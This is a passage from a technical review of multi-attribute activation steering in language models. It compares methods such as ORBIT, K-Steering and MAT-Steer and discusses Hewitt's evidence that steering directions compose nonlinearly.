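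To find out what the shared subspace contributes, Ghasemi and colleagues also combined single-attribute rotations in simpler ways, such as summing their effects or applying them in turn. For empathy with sycophancy, these combinations left sycophancy at its starting score of about 2, while ORBIT raised it to 3.44. For the concise and expert tones, the best simpler combination averaged 6.91 and ORBIT averaged 7.03. They attribute ORBIT's higher scores to the shared subspace, but if ORBIT used its boost here, as it did in the main experiment, the boost could explain the difference equally well.

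Steering toward one tone and away from another worked best. When the target was more casual and less expert, the casual score rose from 1.50 to 8.19 and the expert score fell from 7.31 to 1.41, though coherence dropped by 10 points. These two changes support each other, so the result is weak evidence about combining tones that conflict.

### Whether the comparison was fair to K-Steering

K-Steering hardly beat the unsteered model in this experiment, and with two or three tones it often scored lower. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that instruction training absorbs the gradient signal. But they also ran a weaker version of the method. Their classifier had hidden layers of 128 units instead of 256 and trained for 5 passes over the data instead of 30. They searched steering strengths from 1 to 32, while the original search typically went up to 1,024.

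The limit on strength may explain the results for Qwen2.5 7B, where the tone scores and coherence barely changed from their unsteered values. In the early post, Marks used strengths of about 50 for a Llama model and 500 for a small Qwen model, but these figures may not carry over directly because the right value depends on how many tokens the gradient averages over. In the Llama models, coherence did fall, by about 7 points in the smaller one, so the steering was strong enough to damage the output, and the smaller classifier is a more likely cause.

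The comparison with summed vectors isn't entirely fair either, because ORBIT edits every layer while the summed vector is added at only one. Oozeer and colleagues' test at all layers suggests that ordinary vectors could also have worked better if added at every layer, although repeated additions are more likely to make the output incoherent.

### Gates that learn when to push

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, kept the sum but made each term depend on the token. Their method, MAT-Steer, uses

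h → h + Σ G_k(h) v_k, with G_k(h) = σ(w_k · h + b_k)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so each gate G_k controls how much of its vector is added. The method then rescales the activation to its original length. Training chooses the vectors and the gates together. The main part of the loss compares the whole distribution of steered activations, not just its average, with that of activations from good answers. Other terms penalise open gates on text that is already good, open gates in general, and overlap between the vectors.

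The gates learned to be selective. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on toxic sentences and 0.08 on neutral ones, while the other gates averaged 0.14 on toxic sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy on questions about truthfulness from 49.9% to 61.9%, on toxicity from 48.1% to 57.6% and on social bias from 51.8% to 60.3%. Removing the penalty on overlap lowered accuracy on truthfulness by 2.3 points, while removing either of the penalties on open gates lowered it by 3.9 or 4.6 points. Choosing when to steer therefore mattered more than making the vectors orthogonal.

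Each of these three tests measures one attribute on its own questions, so the results show that the vectors can be used in the same model without ruining each other's effects, but not that one answer can show several attributes. In a test of written answers, MAT-Steer beat the strongest other steering method 55.8% of the time. The comparison used the average over five qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, so MAT-Steer could win without improving every quality.

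MAT-Steer did poorly when Ghasemi and colleagues tested it. On pairs of TraitFactory traits, they measured 1.51 for MAT-Steer, 1.42 for the unsteered model and 3.08 for ORBIT. When they steered for helpful, coherent and concise answers, MAT-Steer lowered helpfulness and coherence and made the answers longer. ORBIT, run without its boost, made them slightly shorter and more coherent and left helpfulness unchanged.

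Gates can also interfere with each other. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* points out that a gate trained for a single attribute receives activations unlike those it was trained on once the pushes for other attributes have changed them. Its remedy is to train the separate gates further with all the pushes active. A variant that takes less computation keeps the first gate fixed and retrains only the second.

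### Repairing the linear method

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, an October 2026 proposal, keeps fixed directions and a single layer but makes three changes. The first clips the range of strengths. The experimenter tries many coefficients, finds the interval around zero in which the behaviour increases steadily with the coefficient, and relabels its ends −1 and 1. If a power-seeking vector works only between −0.6 and 0.5, a strength of 1 means a coefficient of 0.5.

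The second change sets the projection to a target instead of adding a fixed amount. The target lies between the average projection for examples without the trait and the average for examples with it. If two directions overlap, setting the projection on the second changes the projection on the first, so the order matters.

The third change removes this dependence on order. The part of an activation in the plane of two directions u₁ and u₂ can be written as

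z₁u₁ + z₂u₂

and the experimenter sets z₁ and z₂ directly. Changing one leaves the other as it was. The paper calls this orthogonalizing, but u₁ and u₂ still overlap inside the model. For coordinating with other AIs and seeking power, their cosine similarity is 0.87. Raising z₁ by 1 and lowering z₂ by 1 changes the activation by u₁ − u₂, which moves its projections on the two directions by only 0.13 and −0.13. For plain addition, the new coordinates change nothing at all, since adding 1 to z₁ is the same as adding u₁.

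The multiple-choice results for Llama 2 7B Chat fit this analysis. For ten ordered pairs of similar traits, the researchers held one trait at a strength of 1 and measured how far the other could move the model's preference. The range was 1.79 with addition, 3.04 with targets and 3.51 with targets in the new coordinates. With the first trait held at −1 instead, the ranges were 1.55, 3.22 and 3.22. Most of the improvement therefore came from setting targets.

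The results differed in free text, where targets alone moved the judged behaviour by less than 0.2 points on average on a scale from 0 to 10. With the new coordinates as well, the average shifts were 2.2 and 3.3, slightly more than the 1.9 and 2.8 from plain addition. In Qwen3 8B, the full method's multiple-choice range was wider than addition's when the other trait was at −1 (0.69 against 0.54) but narrower when it was at 1 (0.38 against 0.62).

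The main example was a chatbot for psychotherapy that should be warm without being sycophantic. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but it also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding the warmth vector raised warmth to only 30.0, while the full method raised it to 43.0, which was still lower than before steering. Sycophancy was 51.5 in both cases. The training examples hardly distinguish warmth from sycophancy, and a change of coordinates can't add that distinction.

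The team also tried to compare their method with MAT-Steer but could not reproduce its data split or adapt its code. Their unsteered model already scored 89% on the toxicity questions, versus 48% in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, so the results aren't comparable. In their own test, adding the three vectors lowered all the scores, even after clipping. Using targets raised toxicity accuracy to 96% and truthfulness from 63% to 84%, but adding the new coordinates then lowered both slightly.

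### Training, data and tuning

The methods differ most in what an experimenter has to redo when the wanted attributes change.

| Method | What it trains | For a new attribute | For a new combination of known attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Steering | One classifier | Retrain the classifier | Search for a new strength |
| ORBIT | Nothing | Make new contrasting pairs | Recompute the subspace and, if used, tune the boost |
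| MAT-Steer | All vectors and gates together | Retrain everything | Retrain to match the new set |
| Clipping, targets and new coordinates | Nothing | Make a new vector and sweep its range | Recompute a small matrix |

K-Steering's classifier takes little compute to train, but finding the right steering strength takes a lot. Each search used 12 rounds of 20 texts. Six tones have 41 combinations of up to three, so searching all of them at a single layer takes 9,840 texts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the best strength also ranged from 0.7 at layer 4 to 25 at layer 27. During generation, each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, which is hundreds of times the computation of adding a vector but still little compared with running the model.

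ORBIT used up to 150 pairs of contrasting answers per tone, though estimating the second axis of each plane from only ten pairs had little effect on the scores. MAT-Steer needs more labelled data. For the writing test, Nguyen and colleagues started with 500 good and 500 bad examples per attribute, then set some aside for tuning and testing. They also searched 13 layers and a grid of penalty weights, using four large graphics cards.

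Kang and colleagues object that researchers moved on to learned combinations before establishing why plain sums fail, and so gave up the main attraction of steering, that it needs no training. Their own sums needed only a small sweep for each attribute. None of the comparisons in this section gave the plain sum a separate layer and strength for each attribute, so they don't show how much of the advantage of a classifier or a rotation would remain if the sum were well tuned.

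## One direction that steers for four tasks

Even a well-tuned sum of two vectors can fail if the model's response to the sum is unrelated to its response to each vector alone. John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, showed in November 2026 that such vectors exist. In common language models, Hewitt trained a single direction that steers for one of four tasks, depending on how far it moves the activations. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

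### The two experiments

The first experiment uses one vector v and four coefficients, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v makes the model do only the first task, adding α₂v makes it do only the second, and so on. The tasks are ordinary steering goals, such as negative sentiment. To test that one, the model is told, for example, to write a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and a judge model classifies the response as negative or not. Hewitt used positive sentiment in earlier work but switched to negative because the examples were already somewhat positive.

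Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent. In outline, training minimises

Σ [−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, with αᵢv added) + λ KLᵢ]

where the sum runs over the tasks, xᵢ is an instruction and yᵢ is a response that does task i. KL divergence measures how much one set of predictions differs from another. A penalty of this kind usually keeps the steered model's predictions close to the original ones, so that the vector can't succeed by damaging everything else, and λ sets its weight.

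The second experiment uses the same kind of objective for two vectors. Adding v₁ steers for one task, adding v₂ steers for another, and adding v₁ + v₂ steers for a third, unrelated task.

Each result contradicts one part of Olah's account of linear representations. In that account, scaling a direction changes the intensity of its concept, so adding a larger multiple of v should produce more of the same concept, not a different task. Concepts are also combined by adding their directions, so v₁ + v₂ should steer for the first two tasks together.

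### Why a sum can have a new effect

Vectors added to the residual stream don't necessarily have additive effects, even though the stream is a sum of everything the layers have written to it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an earlier note by Hewitt, explains why. Adding a vector at one layer changes what every later layer computes, because the MLPs and the rescaling steps are nonlinear and attention draws on other tokens. A network with no residual stream could also be described as a sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on all the earlier ones.

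The size of the departure from addition can be calculated. Let f(h) be some measured property of the output, such as a score for formality, when the activation at the steered layer is h. For two small pushes a and b,

f(h + a + b) − f(h + a) − f(h + b) + f(h) ≈ aᵀHb

The left side is the effect of both pushes together minus their separate effects, so it would be zero if the effects added. H is the table of second derivatives of f, and its entry Hᵢⱼ describes how the effect of changing number i of the activation depends on number j. The interaction term aᵀHb is the sum of aᵢHᵢⱼbⱼ over all i and j, which is the dot product of a with Hb. Even if a and b are orthogonal, Hb usually points in a different direction from b, so this term need not be zero.

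A two-dimensional example reproduces the second experiment. Let the activation (x, y) start at (0, 0), with the orthogonal pushes a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Suppose later layers compute a score for each of three tasks using the formulas in the table.

| Push | Task 1: x(1 − y) | Task 2: y(1 − x) | Task 3: xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a + b | 0 | 0 | 1 |

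If the effects were additive, the last row would be 1, 1 and 0. The interaction term is −1 for each of the first two tasks and 1 for the third, even though the pushes have a cosine similarity of zero.

Transformers contain products like these. In many current models, the MLP multiplies two functions of the activation, which Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) writes as

W_d(σ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

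Here the W's are matrices of weights, σ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two vectors. For one neuron, and leaving out σ for simplicity, this is (p · h)(q · h), where p and q are that neuron's rows of W_g and W_u. Adding a and b to h produces the cross terms

(p · a)(q · b) + (p · b)(q · a)

These depend on how each push affects the neuron, not on the angle between the pushes. With p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), the neuron computes the score xy from the table.

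The interaction also grows faster than the first-order effects. Doubling both vectors doubles those effects but quadruples the interaction. Small vectors should therefore combine more predictably than large ones, as long as they are large enough to have an effect.

The same second derivatives can make a single vector unreliable. If two prompts produce activations that differ by δ, the effect of adding the vector a differs between them by about δᵀHa, so the vector can raise a score for one prompt and lower it for the other. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes an alternative to the linear hypothesis that allows for this. Under this hypothesis, a concept has a central axis surrounded by sensitive and insensitive sectors, so the same vector can work on one sample and fail on another.

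### Four tasks along one line

The four-task result involves only one vector, but a push can interact with itself. To second order, the score for a task after adding cv is

f(h) + c (g · v) + ½c² vᵀHv

where g contains the first derivatives of f. If vᵀHv is negative, the score can rise to a peak and then fall as the coefficient c increases. Each task has its own f, so the peaks can be at four different coefficients.

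Rescaling is one source of this curvature. Suppose an activation has length 10 and v has length one, at right angles to it. Adding v with coefficients of 5, 10, 20 and 40 turns the activation by about 27, 45, 63 and 76 degrees. After rescaling, the next layer receives four well-separated points on an arc, and training can look for a v that makes the model do a different task at each one. Large coefficients may also help by moving activations outside their usual range, where the model's original training puts little constraint on how later layers respond. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* describes a common criticism of linear steering, that it can change the length of activations so much that they leave this range.

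Hewitt takes the experiments as evidence that the models process directions in a highly nonlinear way. But competition between outputs could produce the same pattern even if every concept's score were linear. In the next table, each task's score is a linear function of c, ordinary text has a fixed score of 1, and the model produces the output with the highest score.

| Coefficient | Task 1: 2c | Task 2: 4c − 3 | Task 3: 6c − 8 | Task 4: 8c − 15 | Result |
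|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | −8 | −15 | Ordinary text |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −7 | Task 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Task 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | Task 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 | 17 | Task 4 |

All four scores rise steadily, as intensity as scaling would predict, yet the output changes from one task to another.

A similar calculation works for the pair of vectors. Suppose v₁ adds 3 to the score for task 1 and 2 to the score for task 3, while v₂ adds 3 to task 2 and 2 to task 3. Alone, v₁ produces task 1 and v₂ produces task 2. Their sum adds 3, 3 and 4 to the three scores, so it produces task 3. In this model, composing the vectors means exactly adding their effects on the scores. Each vector already contributed to task 3, but too weakly for that task to appear in the output.

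This explanation requires tasks that compete, because if one response can easily do two tasks at once, a higher score for one doesn't remove the other. An experimenter could test the explanation by measuring how much v₁ and v₂ each change the probability of responses that do the third task. If both raise it noticeably, the vectors contain a hidden component for that task. If neither does, the effect must come from an interaction in later layers.

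### Whether trained vectors count as features

One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely. With thousands of entries to adjust, gradient descent can easily meet three or four requirements, and the resulting vector may not correspond to any feature the model uses on ordinary text. The linear representation hypothesis is about the model's own concepts, so on this view it doesn't apply to such vectors.

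Hewitt disagrees and sees no reason to call vectors from averaging or sparse autoencoders more natural than trained ones. An average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also odd, and trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" formally and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

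*AxBench* supports the claim about performance, since trained vectors scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. But this doesn't settle whether the trained vectors are natural. Training selects for vectors that change the output, whatever the mechanism, and an effective mechanism may not be one the model uses when it writes without steering.

Park, Choe and Veitch's *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* attempts a definition by stating the hypothesis formally in terms of counterfactual pairs, which differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Such a definition is easiest to satisfy at the end of the network. After the last rescaling, the log-odds of one next token against another are a linear function of the activation, so adding cv changes them by exactly c times a fixed number, and the effects of two vectors add. Steering usually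 happens many layers earlier, where this linearity isn't guaranteed.

Another possible criterion is where a vector moves the activations. Hewitt cites a 2026 post by Africa which argues, partly from a sense of naturalness, that averaged differences should be expected to work. Hewitt sees something in this intuition but doubts that averaged differences necessarily change activations in a natural way. One argument for the intuition is that the later layers were trained on activations from text with the concept and from text without it. The difference of means moves the centre of one group onto the centre of the other, so it should tend to bring activations into a region that those layers already process well. Consistent with this, Im and Li prove that no other constant vector brings activations closer, on average, to their counterparts with the concept. Hewitt's training objective does not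 require the vector to move activations into such a region.

The argument is weaker for individual activations. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a concept from particle physics, points out that the difference of means optimises only the mean response. Large responses from individual pairs can cancel out in that mean.

An averaged vector may also combine several concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method for separating them. It pairs each activation from positive examples with a nearby one from negative examples, trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences, and steers with each of the autoencoder's decoder vectors to find out what it does.

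Even if two averaged vectors are natural by this criterion, their sum may not be. Adding vector a moves an activation h to where activations for text with the first concept usually lie, and adding b does the same for the second. Adding both moves it to h + a + b. Activations for text with both concepts lie near that point only if the model combines the concepts by addition, which is what the experimenter wanted to find out.

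Averaged vectors and autoencoder features, the two kinds of vector that people most often treat as natural, also rarely match each other. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla made steering vectors for 950 concepts, using four methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. If these vectors represent their concepts, splitting them into autoencoder features should recover the feature for the same concept. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly above chance. Some of this mismatch may come from the features' labels, which are often unreliable. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that averaged vectors and labelled features are both the model's real concepts.

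### Many vectors for one behaviour

Successful steering can't settle which vector is the real one, because many vectors have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves this for experimenters who can read and edit the activations at a single layer. The reasoning is easiest to follow for small pushes, whose effect on the output is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix of first derivatives. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

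J(v + n) = Jv

so v and v + n steer equally well. For example, if the output depends only on the first two of three numbers, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) have identical effects, although their cosine similarity is only 0.41. The vectors n with no effect form the null space of J. If the output depends on relatively few of the thousands of dimensions, this space is very large.

The same paper's tests with added orthogonal vectors covered five traits in a Qwen model and a Llama model. The near-equivalence held at strengths from 0 to 3, though the results for sentiment varied more. The experimenters also drew 50 random directions orthogonal to each steering vector and tried each one separately. These directions usually had small effects too.

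However, random directions are an easy test. If 40 out of 4,000 dimensions affect a trait, a random vector of length one has a component of only about 0.1 within those 40, so it would have a small effect even though it isn't exactly in the null space. The experiment therefore shows that many vectors are nearly interchangeable, which is enough to prevent anyone from identifying a unique vector from the model's behaviour.

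Other evidence supports this. In 2024, a researcher who posts as jacob g w, working under Alex Turner, who co-wrote *Activation Addition*, found multiple steering vectors in one model that triggered very similar behaviour. Braun's seven kinds of prompt also produced vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well.

Vectors that are interchangeable alone may not be in a combination. The proof covers only pushes small enough for the linear approximation to hold, where the interaction term is negligible. For stronger pushes, a component n with Jn = 0 can still interact with another vector b, because nᵀHb need not be zero. In the earlier table, adding a alone leaves the score for task 3 at 0, but adding a and b together raises it to 1. Two formality vectors could therefore perform identically when tested separately but interfere to different degrees with the same conciseness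 vector.

### Rings and shells

Hewitt's vectors come from an experimenter's training objective, but networks also learn nonlinear representations without anyone asking for them. Language models, for instance, place the days of the week on a ring, as Engels and colleagues found. In an idealised version, day k has the position

(cos(360°k / 7), sin(360°k / 7))

A linear readout still works here, because the projection onto Monday's position is largest for Monday. Hewitt therefore considers the ring a fairly mild counterexample.

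Steering on a ring is harder than reading from it. Suppose an experimenter wants a vector that turns each day into the next. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Going once around the ring returns to the start, so the seven steps add up to zero. The difference of means is the average of these steps, so it is also zero and contains no information about "the next day", even though each individual step does. Rotating the activation by about 51 degrees in the plane of the ring would work for all seven days.

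The onion-like code that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks is closer to Hewitt's four-task vector, because a vector's length in that code indicates position in the sequence, not the strength of a concept. Training the networks to repeat sequences produced this code without an experimenter designing it, but the networks were much simpler than language models and learned only a toy task. Hewitt also cites Chen and Olah, who found simple counterexamples to strictly linear representations when they encouraged networks to use sparse representations.

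### Implications for ordinary steering vectors

None of this refutes the weak form of the hypothesis from *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which requires only that some concepts have linear directions. Hewitt agrees that the counterexamples leave room for truly linear directions, but thinks linearity isn't dependable enough to build intuitions and safety methods on. Hewitt recommends expecting any intervention to have complicated effects and judging it by thorough tests.

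The experiments also leave open how a network stores its concepts. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate the claim that activations contain concepts as a sum of vectors from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. How later layers respond to an added vector is a further question, because a network could satisfy both claims and still multiply two concepts together in its next MLP. Participants in the discussion of Smith's post similarly argued that linearly stored concepts don't require linear mechanisms, and that the hypothesis is much weaker if the mechanisms are substantially nonlinear.

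*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* takes the opposite position. It argues that much existing work already points to mostly linear representations, which would be the best case for understanding and controlling networks. The success of simple steering partly supports this. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that respond sensibly to added information. That would explain why adding a direction often works, but it would not make the method reliable.

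These experiments show that a direction can have different meanings at different strengths, and that two vectors that work alone may not work together. Steering a model successfully with a vector therefore doesn't prove that the vector represents a single concept. But Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a difference of means behaves the same way.

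Ordinary vectors vary widely in how strongly they interact. In *PERSONA*, with the outgoing vector held fixed, changing the strength of the compassionate vector hardly affected extraversion, so any interaction was small over the range tested. The two halves of Syed's edit to Qwen interacted strongly. With both in place, the model finished its reasoning on more than twice as many problems as it would have if their separate effects had simply added up. Syed had trained the edit only to make the model solve problems, so strong interactions can arise without being an explicit goal of training.

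Experimenters can measure the interaction between any two vectors, a and b, by comparing the average score for one attribute without steering, with a, with b and with both. Suppose the scores are 2, 5, 3 and 4. Vector a adds 3 and b adds 1, so the score with both would be 6 if the effects simply added. It is 4, so the interaction is −2. The second-order formula predicts that halving the strength of both vectors will shrink the interaction to about a quarter. If it doesn't, the vectors are too strong for that approximation.
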